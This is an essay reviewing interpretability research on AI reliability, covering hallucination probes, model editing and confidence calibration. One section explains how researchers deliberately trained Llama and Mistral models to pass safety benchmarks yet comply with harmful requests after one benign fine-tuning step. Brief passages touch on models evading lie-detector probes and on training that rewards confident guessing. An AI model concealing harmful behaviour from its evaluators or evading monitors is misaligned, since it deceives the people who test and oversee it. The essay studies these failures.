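Metzinger also made an argument that does not depend on anyone's motives, which is that good, robust AI lets an untrustworthy government or corporation behave unethically more effectively. Making a face-recognition system work in any light makes it more useful both to a hospital identifying unconscious patients and to a police force identifying protesters. Liu and colleagues in effect answer this by using "trustworthy AI" mainly for the technology, while neighboring labels such as "responsible AI" include duties for its users. In that usage, calling a model trustworthy is a claim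 about how it performs and leaves open whether anyone should trust the organization that runs it.

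## Why looking inside a model is said to make it more reliable

Most evidence about how well a model performs comes from its outputs. Developers ask it questions, check the answers and report a score. Many interpretability researchers think people also need evidence from a model's activations and weights before they rely on it. They support this view with a general argument about the limits of testing and with practical results, which are more mixed than one would expect from the argument.

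### The argument from internals

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Output tests cover only some of the inputs that a model will receive.
2. Models that behave alike on the tested inputs can differ inside, in ways that make them behave differently later.
3. Researchers can detect some of these differences by examining the models' internals.
4. Internal evidence can therefore justify more trust than output tests can alone.

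Suppose two models give identical answers to a bank's 1,000 test questions. One takes each fee from a table that the bank includes in the prompt. The other repeats fees it memorized in training, which are still current. When the bank changes its fees, only the first model stays accurate. An engineer could have discovered this beforehand by altering the activations at the table's position and seeing whether the answer changed. But the engineer could also have put a false fee in the table and asked the question again, which requires no access to the model's internals. The example therefore doesn't show that looking inside is necessary. Looking inside is most valuable when nobody has thought of a test that would reveal the difference, or when nobody can run it.

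Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, applies the argument to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values and intentions. Developers mostly pursue it by training models on human ratings of their answers and by careful prompting. Naseem writes that both methods treat the model as a black box and give limited guarantees about how it will behave in new situations or on adversarial inputs.

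Gupta and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their review of the TrustNLP workshop. They write that output tests systematically underestimate what a model might do, and they want internal probes to become a standard part of evaluation. Some of their evidence supports this well, including a 2025 study by Hong and colleagues on unlearning, where developers try to make a model forget something it learned. The unlearning methods barely altered the internal vectors that carried a concept and mostly suppressed them while the model ran, so people could still recover the knowledge. Other examples are less relevant because they come from output tests. Researchers found some hidden weaknesses by automating the search for attacks, and others by giving a model more tools to choose from. These cases are evidence that weak output tests miss faults, a problem that better output tests might also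 solve.

### Models that pass every test and fail after an update

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, give the second premise a mathematical proof. They start with a set O of forbidden pairs (x, y), such as a request for help building a bomb and a reply with working instructions. A model f is aligned if f(x) ≠ y for every pair in O. They then consider what happens when someone updates the model with one step of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the error on some examples V:

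$$\theta^{+} = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; V)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, α for the step size and 𝓛 for the error. Bakman and colleagues prove that, for any O and V, a model can be aligned before the update and produce a forbidden output after it, even if the examples in V are harmless. No black-box test of the original model can rule this out, even with unlimited questions.

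The proof relies on the fact that different weights can compute the same function. Write the last part of the network as two matrices that act in turn, f(x) = W₂W₁x, and take any invertible matrix A. The weights

$$W_1' = A W_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2 A^{-1}$$

produce exactly the same outputs, because A and its inverse cancel. But the change that gradient descent makes to each matrix depends on the values in the other one, so the two versions respond differently to the same update.

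An example with single numbers in place of matrices shows this. One model multiplies its input by 1 twice, and another multiplies it by 10 and then by 0.1. Both return every input unchanged, so nobody can distinguish them by asking questions. Each is then trained for one step on a single example, with input 1 and correct answer 2, using squared error and a step size of 0.1. Each weight rises by 0.1 times the other weight in the same model. In the first model, both weights become 1.1, so the model now multiplies inputs by 1.21. In the second, 10 becomes 10.01 and 0.1 becomes 1.1, so the model multiplies inputs by about 11. With two or more hidden units, A can be chosen so that the updated model gives a particular forbidden answer to a particular question.

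The theorem covers only models that output a single number and are trained to minimize squared error, and the update may change only the last two linear layers. The model must make some error on V, and two further conditions exclude special cases in which the geometry of the examples would block the construction. Bakman and colleagues state that the construction extends to other differentiable measures of error, but they write out the proof only for squared error. Choosing A to build the fragile model also requires knowing V and the step size. The theorem therefore shows that a fragile model exists for each update, but not that ordinary training produces one.

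To test whether language models can behave this way, the researchers deliberately trained fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. The training rewarded each model for refusing with its current weights and for giving harmful answers with the weights it would have after one training step on 32 ordinary instruction-following examples from the Alpaca dataset. The table gives the average safety score on AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful requests. A score of 1 means that every answer was safe.

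| Model | Before update | Same Alpaca examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly (instructions) | GSM8K (math problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.975 |
| Llama, fragile | 0.954 | 0.085 | 0.094 | 0.223 | 0.923 |
| Mistral, original | 0.852 | 0.809 | 0.851 | 0.788 | 0.786 |
| Mistral, fragile | 0.948 | 0.044 | 0.232 | 0.080 | 0.853 |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral scored higher than the original, so a buyer who relied on this test would have preferred it. After one step on harmless examples, it complied with nearly every request. Factual accuracy also fell, with the fragile Llama answering 55% of trivia questions correctly before the update and 6% after it. The trigger was fairly specific, however, since one step on math problems had little effect, and the training failed when the researchers used a step one-tenth the size of the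 one used for the table.

Bakman and colleagues do not claim that such models arise by accident. They also acknowledge that their trained models, unlike those in the proof, do not behave exactly like safe ones, so enough testing might expose them. But they say an adversary can train the model to pass any fixed benchmark. In a separate experiment, the number of random responses that could stay hidden in a model until an update grew roughly in proportion to its trainable parameters.

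This strongly supports the claim that models can behave alike while differing inside, but gives weaker support to the claim that researchers can detect the difference. Any two models have different weights, and Bakman and colleagues leave methods for identifying the fragile one from its internals to future work. A developer who plans an update can apply it to a copy and repeat the tests, which would reveal the fault from outputs alone. That option is unavailable when a company publishes a model's weights and others train it on their own data.

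### Diagnosing, monitoring and changing

Evidence about a model's internal workings makes the model more reliable only if someone uses it. The three main uses are diagnosing faults, monitoring the model while it runs, and changing its internal computation.

Fixing an error requires identifying its true cause, which is easy to get wrong. Gupta and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which linear probes appeared to distinguish types of reasoning inside a model with high accuracy but were actually detecting differences in task format. Someone who trusted the probes might have spent months trying to improve a type of reasoning that the model did not perform separately.

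Monitoring requires less understanding than diagnosis, because a probe can warn of errors without detecting what causes them. The model may never use the information that the probe extracts, but this matters much less for monitoring. A monitor does have to work on the inputs that the model receives in practice, add something to what the model's outputs already reveal, and prompt a useful response, such as declining to answer. It can also stop working if the model learns to evade the probe during training, which Naseem notes as a difficulty for lie detectors.

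Changing the model is the most demanding of the three uses. The engineer must alter a component that influences the fault, and the change must correct the fault however a user phrases the question, without harming anything else the model does well. Factual errors are a good place to compare the three uses because researchers can check the answers.

### Flagging invented details as a model writes

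Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers. They chose these details, which they call entities, because each has clear boundaries in the text. A monitor can score an entity as soon as the model writes it, whereas a whole claim may not be clear until the end of the sentence.

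To get labels for training the probes, the researchers had open models answer thousands of questions that invite specific details, for example about medicine, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity in the answers and marked it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinations. A person independently labeled 50 of the entities, and the labels matched in 84% of cases. The researchers also inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labeling system caught 729 of them (81%) but also flagged 16% of the entities the researchers had not changed.

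The probe gives every token i a probability of belonging to a hallucinated entity:

$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$$

The vector h_i holds the activations at that token, from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because the error may lie in only one of them, such as the last two digits of "born in 2002". The researchers also trained a stronger version with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's earlier layers. Unlike a linear probe, these adapters can alter what the model writes, but a penalty on such changes kept them very small and weakened detection only slightly.

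Obeso and colleagues compared the probes with three uncertainty measures that need no labels. Perplexity is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens it generated, and entropy is high when it spread its probability over many possible next tokens. Semantic entropy requires sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning and measuring how widely the model's probability is spread across the groups. The table gives each method's AUROC for separating hallucinated entities from supported ones.

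| Method | Long answers, Llama 8B | Long answers, Llama 70B | Trivia, Llama 8B | Trivia, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.706 | 0.902 | 0.812 |
| Entropy | 0.742 | 0.712 | 0.938 | 0.842 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.719 | 0.714 | 0.910 | 0.810 |
| Linear probe | 0.854 | 0.867 | 0.918 | 0.948 |
| LoRA probe | 0.894 | 0.905 | 0.965 | 0.983 |

On long answers, the linear probe beat the best of the three uncertainty measures by 0.09 for the smaller model and 0.15 for the larger one. On trivia questions, where the researchers scored only the answer itself, entropy slightly outperformed the linear probe for the smaller model. All of these test questions resemble the training questions, so the results don't measure performance on unfamiliar data.

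The scores may also be somewhat too high, because the same system labeled the training data and the long test answers. If its web searches tend to miss obscure but real people, the system will label those people as hallucinations, and a probe that has learned to flag obscure names will score higher for repeating the mistake. Random labeling errors would instead lower a good probe's score.

A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. At a threshold that flags 10% of supported entities, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the hallucinated ones in the larger model's long answers, compared with 65% for the linear probe and 39% for semantic entropy. Suppose an answer contains 100 entities, of which 10 are hallucinated. The LoRA probe would catch about 7, but it would also flag 9 of the 90 supported ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. A lawyer checking citations might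 accept this, since looking up 16 is quicker than looking up 100, but would miss about 3 hallucinated ones.

Obeso and colleagues also used the warnings to make the system stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score passed a threshold, testing this on short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. Without monitoring, the 70-billion-parameter Llama attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised its accuracy on the questions it attempted, but cutting hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider the probes too unreliable for live products.

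### Editing facts from the inside

A monitor can stop a wrong answer but can't correct it. Research on model editing aims to find where a model stores an individual fact and change it without retraining. To locate the fact, researchers often use activation patching. For example, they might run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", then scramble the name so that the model no longer answers "Paris". They then restore the original activations one place at a time. If restoring one layer's activations brings "Paris" back, that layer appears to contribute to recalling the fact.

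In 2022, Meng and colleagues used this approach to guide an editing method called ROME. It adds a simple correction to the weight matrix W of one layer:

$$W' = W + u v^\top, \qquad W'k = Wk + (v^\top k)\,u$$

Here k is the matrix's input vector when the model processes the subject's name. The editor chooses v so that vᵀk is large for the Eiffel Tower and close to zero for other subjects, and chooses u to push the model towards the new answer. A later method, MEMIT, makes such changes in several layers.

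These edits often change the answer, but that does not confirm the diagnosis. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) cites work by Hase and colleagues in which the same kind of edit succeeded in layers where the fact was supposedly not stored. It explains that a layer can contain pathways that are dormant in normal use but affect the output when an edit pushes activations along them, so the edit can work even if the model stores the fact elsewhere.

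A changed answer also does not mean that the model has replaced the old fact. A thorough edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome would also change the model's answer about which country it is in. Edits with ROME and MEMIT often fail to spread to related facts. According to *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Kholmovaia, 2026), this is because they suppress the old fact without overwriting it. The study identified a small set of weights on which edits to many different facts depend. Applying a mask based on this set during editing reduced the success rate from 98% to 38%. This is good causal evidence that most edits need the shared mechanism, although 38% evidently succeeded without it. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that progress in the field is illusory because editing methods reach the target answer by exploiting shortcuts in the network.

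A more direct test of the repair route is whether an intervention can turn wrong answers into right ones. Gupta and colleagues summarize a 2026 workshop paper by Zacharie Bugaud, who found that changing activations in a single layer easily corrupted correct recall but rarely repaired incorrect recall. They infer a fundamental asymmetry in how models store knowledge. A simpler possibility is that most complicated mechanisms are easier to break than to repair. Some wrong answers may also concern facts the model never learned, which no change to its activations would retrieve. In either case, the finding undermines the common inference that adjusting a layer will correct wrong answers if disrupting it destroys correct ones. Such disruption shows little more than that the layer is involved in producing the correct answers.

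Other results are more encouraging. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) examined edited models and consistently found that attention in the middle and later layers mostly promoted the new answer, while attention and feed-forward components together suppressed the old one. They used this diagnosis to choose where to steer activations, without changing the weights, and report strong results on two benchmarks with GPT2-XL and LLaMA2-7B. Scialanga (2025) addresses the problem of related facts by steering over a range of paraphrases and logical implications instead of a single prompt, and reports more robust edits than earlier methods.

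These methods still install an answer the editor chose. In CounterFact, one of the two benchmarks Cao and colleagues used, the new answers are deliberately false, so a good score shows that the editor can change what the model says, not that the change corrects an error. The same technique could presumably install a true answer, but the editor would first have to know which of the model's answers were wrong and what the right ones were. A bank that knew which of its fees the model got wrong could simply put the correct fees in the prompt.

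### Whether a check on outputs would do as well

Even if internal methods work, a method that uses only inputs and outputs may work just as well with less effort. For monitoring, though, internal methods can take less computation to run. A linear probe needs one weighted sum per token, using activations that the model has already computed. Semantic entropy requires the model to generate several answers, and systems that verify claims by searching the web can need multiple searches for each of the many claims in a single sentence. Most of the work in building a probe is labeling the training data. A probe also requires access to activations, which most customers of commercial models don't have.

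Probes were also more accurate than the uncertainty measures on long answers, but this may be due to their training data rather than to looking inside the model. Obeso and colleagues trained the main probes on about 25,000 labeled answers, while the uncertainty measures used no labels. A fairer test would compare the probes with a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the text. In an experiment close to this, the researchers fed text written by one model to a second model and applied a probe to the second model's activations. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when the probe was applied to the activations of the model that wrote the text.

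The second model had no access to what happened inside the first, so most of the signal must be available to a well-informed reader of the text. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes mostly capture general features of factuality rather than signals specific to one model. This makes it less plausible that the probes work mainly by detecting a signal, found only inside the model generating the text, that it is making something up. The result is useful for practical monitoring, because a bank could monitor a commercial model from outside by running an open model alongside it, although this requires extra computation. Larger models made better monitors in this experiment, but their probes also had more trainable parameters, which may account for part of the advantage.

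Prompting is a strong alternative to editing a model's activations when the aim is to change its answers. *Function vectors as a model diffing tool*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one author's small test on a model trained to give bad medical advice. The author searched 1,008 components and selected 17 attention heads. Copying the activations of these heads from the original model made 27 of 36 answers safe, compared with 3 without the copying and 30 for the original model. Of the activation methods tested, only this one outperformed a prompt with a few examples of good answers. The test traces most of the fault to a small part of the network, which is an impressive diagnosis, but the repair is of limited use because anyone who has the original model can use that instead.

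*The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) reports that a change of prompt can also improve factual recall. Its method, MEMENTO, adds a prefix to the prompt without changing the model's weights. In unedited models, it raised average accuracy from 35.8% to 55.1%, as judged by another language model. Many of the initial errors were therefore failures to retrieve answers that the models could produce with a better prompt. The same prefix recovered original answers from models that researchers had edited with MEMIT, which fits the finding that such edits suppress facts without erasing them. Someone testing only outputs could therefore also have discovered the hidden knowledge if they had thought of the right prompt.

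## How a model represents its own uncertainty, and whether reading it improves calibration

A monitor for invented details only has to rank answers by how likely they are to be wrong, but calibration requires the confidence values themselves to be accurate. Researchers have found neurons that lower a language model's confidence and activation patterns that predict whether its answer will be correct. Several teams have used such findings to reduce calibration error, sometimes by a large factor, but they have not compared their methods with temperature scaling, the standard correction that uses only the model's outputs.

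### Neurons that turn confidence down

After its last layer, a transformer normalizes the residual stream and multiplies it by an output matrix, the unembedding, to get a logit for each token in its vocabulary. This normalization, LayerNorm, subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so doubling the vector's length does not change the result. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied a few neurons in the last layer whose output weights were large but had almost no direct effect on any logit. This was puzzling because training penalizes large weights, so a network tends to keep them only if they are useful.

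The explanation lies in the unembedding. In GPT-2 Small, it converts 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, but it nearly ignores about a dozen directions in the residual stream. The puzzling neurons write almost entirely in those directions. This makes the vector longer, so LayerNorm divides it by a larger number and shrinks the part that the unembedding does use. Let v be that part and n the part that the unembedding ignores. If both have a mean of zero and are perpendicular, then, leaving aside learned offsets,

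$$\text{logits} \approx \frac{\sqrt{d}\; W_U v}{\sqrt{\lVert v \rVert^2 + \lVert n \rVert^2}}$$

where W_U is the unembedding and d is the number of entries in the vector. Suppose v has length 3 and n starts at zero. If the neurons then write a vector of length 4 in the ignored directions, the total length rises from 3 to 5, and every logit shrinks to 3/5 of its former value. This is the same as temperature scaling with T = 5/3. In a two-way choice, a confidence of 0.90 falls to 0.79 and the favored option stays the same. Researchers call these entropy neurons, because entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Unlike a fixed T, an entropy neuron's activation depends on the text, so its effect can differ from one token to the next.

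To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron's activation at its average value and measured how much the model's training loss changed. They then repeated the test while holding LayerNorm's divisor constant. Holding it constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect on loss for six entropy neurons. The researchers found similar neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

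In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. The model became much more confident during the second occurrence because it could repeat the first. When the researchers stopped one entropy neuron's activation from rising above its average from the first occurrence, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been limiting the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right and prevented very large losses when it was confidently wrong.

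The team also discovered token-frequency neurons, which move a model's predictions towards or away from how common each token is in general. When a model is uncertain about the next token, it can do fairly well by predicting tokens according to these frequencies, and Pythia 410M's less confident predictions were closer to them. One neuron moved predictions closer to the frequencies by suppressing common tokens, because the model was, on average, predicting those tokens more often than their frequency justified.

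These experiments establish that some neurons regulate confidence. But they measured entropy and loss, which are only proxies for calibration, so the model's confidence could still be too high or too low.

### What changes after pretraining

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. In post-training, developers teach this base model to follow instructions, often using people's ratings of its answers. Post-training can damage calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's token probabilities were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards.

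They also explain why pretraining favors calibration. If a model gave too much probability to its likeliest responses, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its training loss. Training should therefore remove this error in any model flexible enough to make that adjustment. Entropy neurons are one place where a network could make a similar adjustment, so researchers studying how post-training changes a model had reason to examine them.

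Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and post-trained versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In each model, they identified entropy neurons by taking the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and selecting the ten with the least direct effect on the logits. Eight to ten of these were the same before and after post-training, and the weights of the shared neurons had hardly changed. They conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence between base and post-trained models.

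This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because Du and colleagues compared the neurons' weights but not their activations. An entropy neuron with unchanged weights could still lower the model's confidence less if post-training changed the earlier layers that activate it. The study does rule out the simplest explanation, that post-training replaces or rewrites these neurons.

Post-training also seems to preserve information about truth. Du and colleagues trained probes on base models to separate true statements from false ones, such as claims about which country a city is in. On the post-trained models, these probes were at most 2.3 percentage points less accurate than probes trained on those models directly, and they were often more accurate. However, judging whether a statement in a prompt is true is a different task from predicting whether the model's own answer will be right.

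### Accuracy and stated confidence as separate directions

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miranda Muqing Miao and Lyle Ungar looked for information about a model's own accuracy and compared it with the model's stated confidence. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on four datasets, covering mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions. One prompt asked the model only to solve a problem. A second asked how confident it was that it could solve the problem, without solving it. A joint prompt asked for both.

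To measure accuracy more finely than right or wrong, they sampled 50 solutions per question and used the share that were correct. They then trained two ridge regressions, which are linear probes with a penalty on large weights. One predicted this share from activations under the solving prompt, and the other predicted the stated confidence from activations under the confidence prompt. Both used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

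In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on test data (R² of 0.55 and 0.85), so the activations carried considerable information about both. Miao and Ungar then compared the two probes' weight vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in a space of roughly 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, so the probes' directions were almost unrelated.

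Two perpendicular weight vectors could still belong to overlapping sets of directions, so Miao and Ungar extracted ten directions for each property and removed one set at a time from the activations. A probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its R² without the accuracy directions, and a probe for accuracy kept 72% to 96% without the confidence directions. These results are better evidence of separation than the cosine alone. But in the same analysis, the accuracy directions uniquely explained only 17% to 28% of the variation in accuracy, and the two properties shared very little, so the strength of the accuracy signal depends considerably on the measure used.

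For a second measure, Miao and Ungar averaged the activations for questions with high stated confidence and subtracted the average for questions with low stated confidence. They did the same for high and low accuracy, then took the cosine between the two differences. The cosine rose to +0.26 under the confidence-only prompt but fell to −0.63 under the joint prompt, which they call the "reasoning contamination effect".

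The cosine of +0.26 is compatible with the one below 0.04 because the first compares differences between averages and the second compares regression weights. Suppose that one activation, a, tracks accuracy and another, b, tracks stated confidence, and that both vary equally. The regression weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0, even if a and b are correlated. If their correlation across questions is 0.13, questions with high accuracy also have a slightly higher b. The difference between averages is then proportional to (1, 0.13) for accuracy and (0.13, 1) for confidence, which gives a cosine of about 0.26. A correlation of −0.35 would give about −0.62. The cosine between the differences can therefore change sign while the probes' regression weights stay perpendicular. In this example, a change from positive to negative would mean that the model had begun to express more confidence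 on questions it was more likely to get wrong.

The two values also come from different layers, +0.26 from layer 21 and −0.63 from layer 15, so the drop within any single layer is smaller than the difference between the two values. The word "reasoning" is also questionable, because the joint prompt asks for the confidence rating before the solution, and the researchers recorded activations before the model had written either. The effect may have come from the instruction to solve the problem, but it could not have come from the act of reasoning.

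### Steering the model to state its likely accuracy

To vary the model's stated confidence, Miao and Ungar asked each question in 11 versions, ranging from one with a note advising the model to assume the answer was wrong to one with no note. For each question, they subtracted the model's average activations when it gave low confidence ratings from those when it gave high ratings. They then averaged these differences over many questions to get a steering vector. Because they compared activations within a single question, the question's difficulty and topic could not affect the comparison.

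Adding multiples of this vector raised or lowered the stated confidence. On the mathematics problems, Llama's average confidence rating was 45.3% without steering, 18.2% with a multiple of −0.75 and 85.8% with +0.75. Vectors from the mathematics data also changed ratings on the other datasets, although Qwen's ratings moved much less there. Vectors from base models could also steer their post-trained versions.

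Applying the same shift to every question would not make confidence track accuracy, so the full method has two stages. First, the accuracy probe estimates how likely the model is to solve the question, and the researchers adjust this estimate with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve to labeled validation data. Second, they look up the amount of steering that made the model's average stated confidence on validation questions match the adjusted estimate. For example, if the estimate is 30%, the matching multiple for Llama is about −0.5, which gave an average rating of 29.3%. The model states its confidence in one pass and solves the problem in another, because steering under the joint prompt made its solutions less accurate.

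The table gives the results, which cover only the mathematics dataset. SteerConf is a rival method that combines ratings from cautious and confident prompts.

| Model | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated | ECE, SteerConf | ECE, steered | Brier, stated | Brier, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.684 | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.735 | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 | 0.159 | 0.021 |
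| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.035 |

Steering reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 4.0 for Llama, 10.6 for Mistral and 3.4 for Qwen, compared with unsteered stated confidence. Miao and Ungar describe this as a 4–7× improvement, but only the Llama result falls within that range. They seem to have computed the Brier scores against each question's share of correct solutions, whereas the usual score compares confidence with a single right or wrong answer. This makes the scores look unusually low, because a question that the model solves half the time adds at least 0.25 to an ordinary Brier score but can add zero to theirs.

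The comparison also favors steering, because the steered ratings benefited from labeled data and the unsteered ones did not. A fairer baseline would fit the same kind of curve to the unsteered ratings. More importantly, the adjusted probe already produces a confidence estimate before any steering, and a developer could show that number to the user. The table doesn't include the probe's own error, so we cannot tell whether making the model write the number adds anything except convenience.

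The results also do not establish that the model estimates its own ability. The probe uses activations from before the model answers, and it may mostly detect how hard the question is. A classifier given only the question's text might detect this too, but Miao and Ungar did not test one.

### Where the signals are

A direction in activation space can draw on a few components of a network or on nearly all of them. Evidence suggests that a model's stated confidence depends heavily on a few components, while information about whether its answers are correct is spread across many.

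In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied stated confidence in two 3-billion-parameter models. The models answered factual questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it with the correct one, as if the model had written it, and compared the activations. They used cases where this replacement sharply lowered the model's preference for high ratings over low ones. They traced the connections that carried the difference and found a circuit that used less than 0.6% of the possible connections in each model. Removing this circuit eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings.

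These cases are unusual because the model was less confident in the correct answer than in its own wrong one. Since the model had not chosen the correct answer, the circuit may also partly respond to whether an answer is the one the model would likely give.

The researchers then changed the activations of the ten most important components, using the same adjustment for every question. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, replacing the components' outputs in Llama-3.2-3B with fixed averages cut ECE from 0.570 to 0.018 and the Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. But a model that was right 20% of the time and always gave a confidence rating of 0.20 would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.16, so a low ECE doesn't show that the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. In a second approach, which shifted the activations by an adjustable amount, raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 reduced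 Llama's ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The stronger setting apparently made the average rating more accurate but the ratings less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) presents a method that uses a model's activations to correct its answer probabilities. To investigate why it worked, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features and selected 300 that seemed relevant to correctness. Removing these one at a time changed ECE by a negligible 0.0125 percentage points on average. Amplifying the 128 most helpful features together slightly worsened both accuracy and ECE. Individual attention heads carried little information either. Among the 960 heads of one model, the best explained 8.5% of the variation in the target, and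 it took 526 heads to account for 80% of the total signal.

These results are compatible with the single direction for accuracy that Miao and Ungar found, since one direction can put a small weight on each of thousands of activations. Miao and Ungar also predicted how often the model will solve a question, whereas the CORAL probe predicts the error remaining in the model's own probabilities, which is harder. If many features carry overlapping information, removing any one of them will have little effect even when they matter together.

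CORAL itself uses the whole activation vector, so it can combine many weak signals. For each option j in a multiple-choice question, the model assigns a probability p_j, and the label y_j is 1 if the option is correct and 0 if not. A small neural network learns to predict the remaining error from the activations:

$$r_j = y_j - p_j$$

The method adjusts the predicted errors to sum to zero, adds them to the model's probabilities, replaces any negative values with zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Suppose the model gives four options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the network predicts errors of −0.2, +0.2, 0 and 0. The new probabilities are 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, so the answer changes from the first option to the second. The method corrects only the final probabilities and doesn't change the model's activations, although Miao and colleagues describe it as steering.

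On a held-out part of MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, CORAL cut the ECE of Mistral-7B-Instruct from 18.5% to 3.3% and raised its accuracy from 61.3% to 64.2%. The Brier score fell from 0.226 to 0.179. On RACE, a reading test, accuracy rose much more, from 61.4% to 74.9%, but ECE barely moved because it was already about 3%. The researchers had trained that probe partly on 5,000 RACE questions, so some of the gain may come from training on the same kind of test. However, the probe also raised accuracy from 61.9% to 73.5% on science questions from a benchmark that was not in its training data.

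On commonsense questions with Qwen, a competing method called CCPS had a lower ECE than CORAL (7.1% against 10.3%) and a lower Brier score (0.065 against 0.098). Miao and colleagues nevertheless write that CORAL had the lowest Brier score for all three models on that test.

### A failure to read the signal, or a reward for guessing

Miao and Ungar conclude that models' stated overconfidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". They argue that a model's activations contain the information needed for accurate confidence, but the process that produces its stated confidence fails to use it. The best evidence is that probes can predict accuracy, that the activation directions for accuracy and stated confidence are nearly unrelated, and that a separate system can bring stated confidence closer to accuracy. CORAL adds evidence from post-trained models, whose activations also contained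 information missing from their output probabilities.

Kalai and colleagues attribute overconfidence to what training and testing reward. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, so even an unlikely guess scores better on average than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Developers who choose training methods that raise these scores will tend to produce models that guess.

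"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. With t = 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so abstaining is better. At 95%, the expected score is +0.5, so answering is better. The paper argues that established benchmarks should adopt this rule, because a few specialized hallucination tests cannot outweigh the many tests that reward guessing.

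This explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but it explains less convincingly why a model overstates its confidence. A benchmark that grades only the answer gives a model no reason to state 95% confidence instead of 40%, but human raters may give it one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how reward models, which developers train to imitate people's ratings, can inherit the raters' preference for confident and fluent answers. A model trained to score well with such a reward model could learn to sound confident even when no benchmark grades its stated confidence.

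The accounts are compatible because one concerns what happens inside a model and the other why training produces that behaviour. Rewarding confident language could teach a model to choose its confidence ratings without using the information about accuracy elsewhere in its activations. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite evidence that activations contain such information. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also treats scoring and human feedback as complementary causes of hallucination, and discusses evidence that models carry usable signals of uncertainty.

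Rewards in post-training cannot explain why the base models in Miao and Ungar's experiments already gave poorly calibrated ratings. These models had learned from text in which people rarely attach accurate percentages to their claims, so they may have had little opportunity to learn the skill. The readout account explains little about where the errors come from. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A better readout cannot recover a birthday the model never learned, but it could help the model warn that its answer is a guess.

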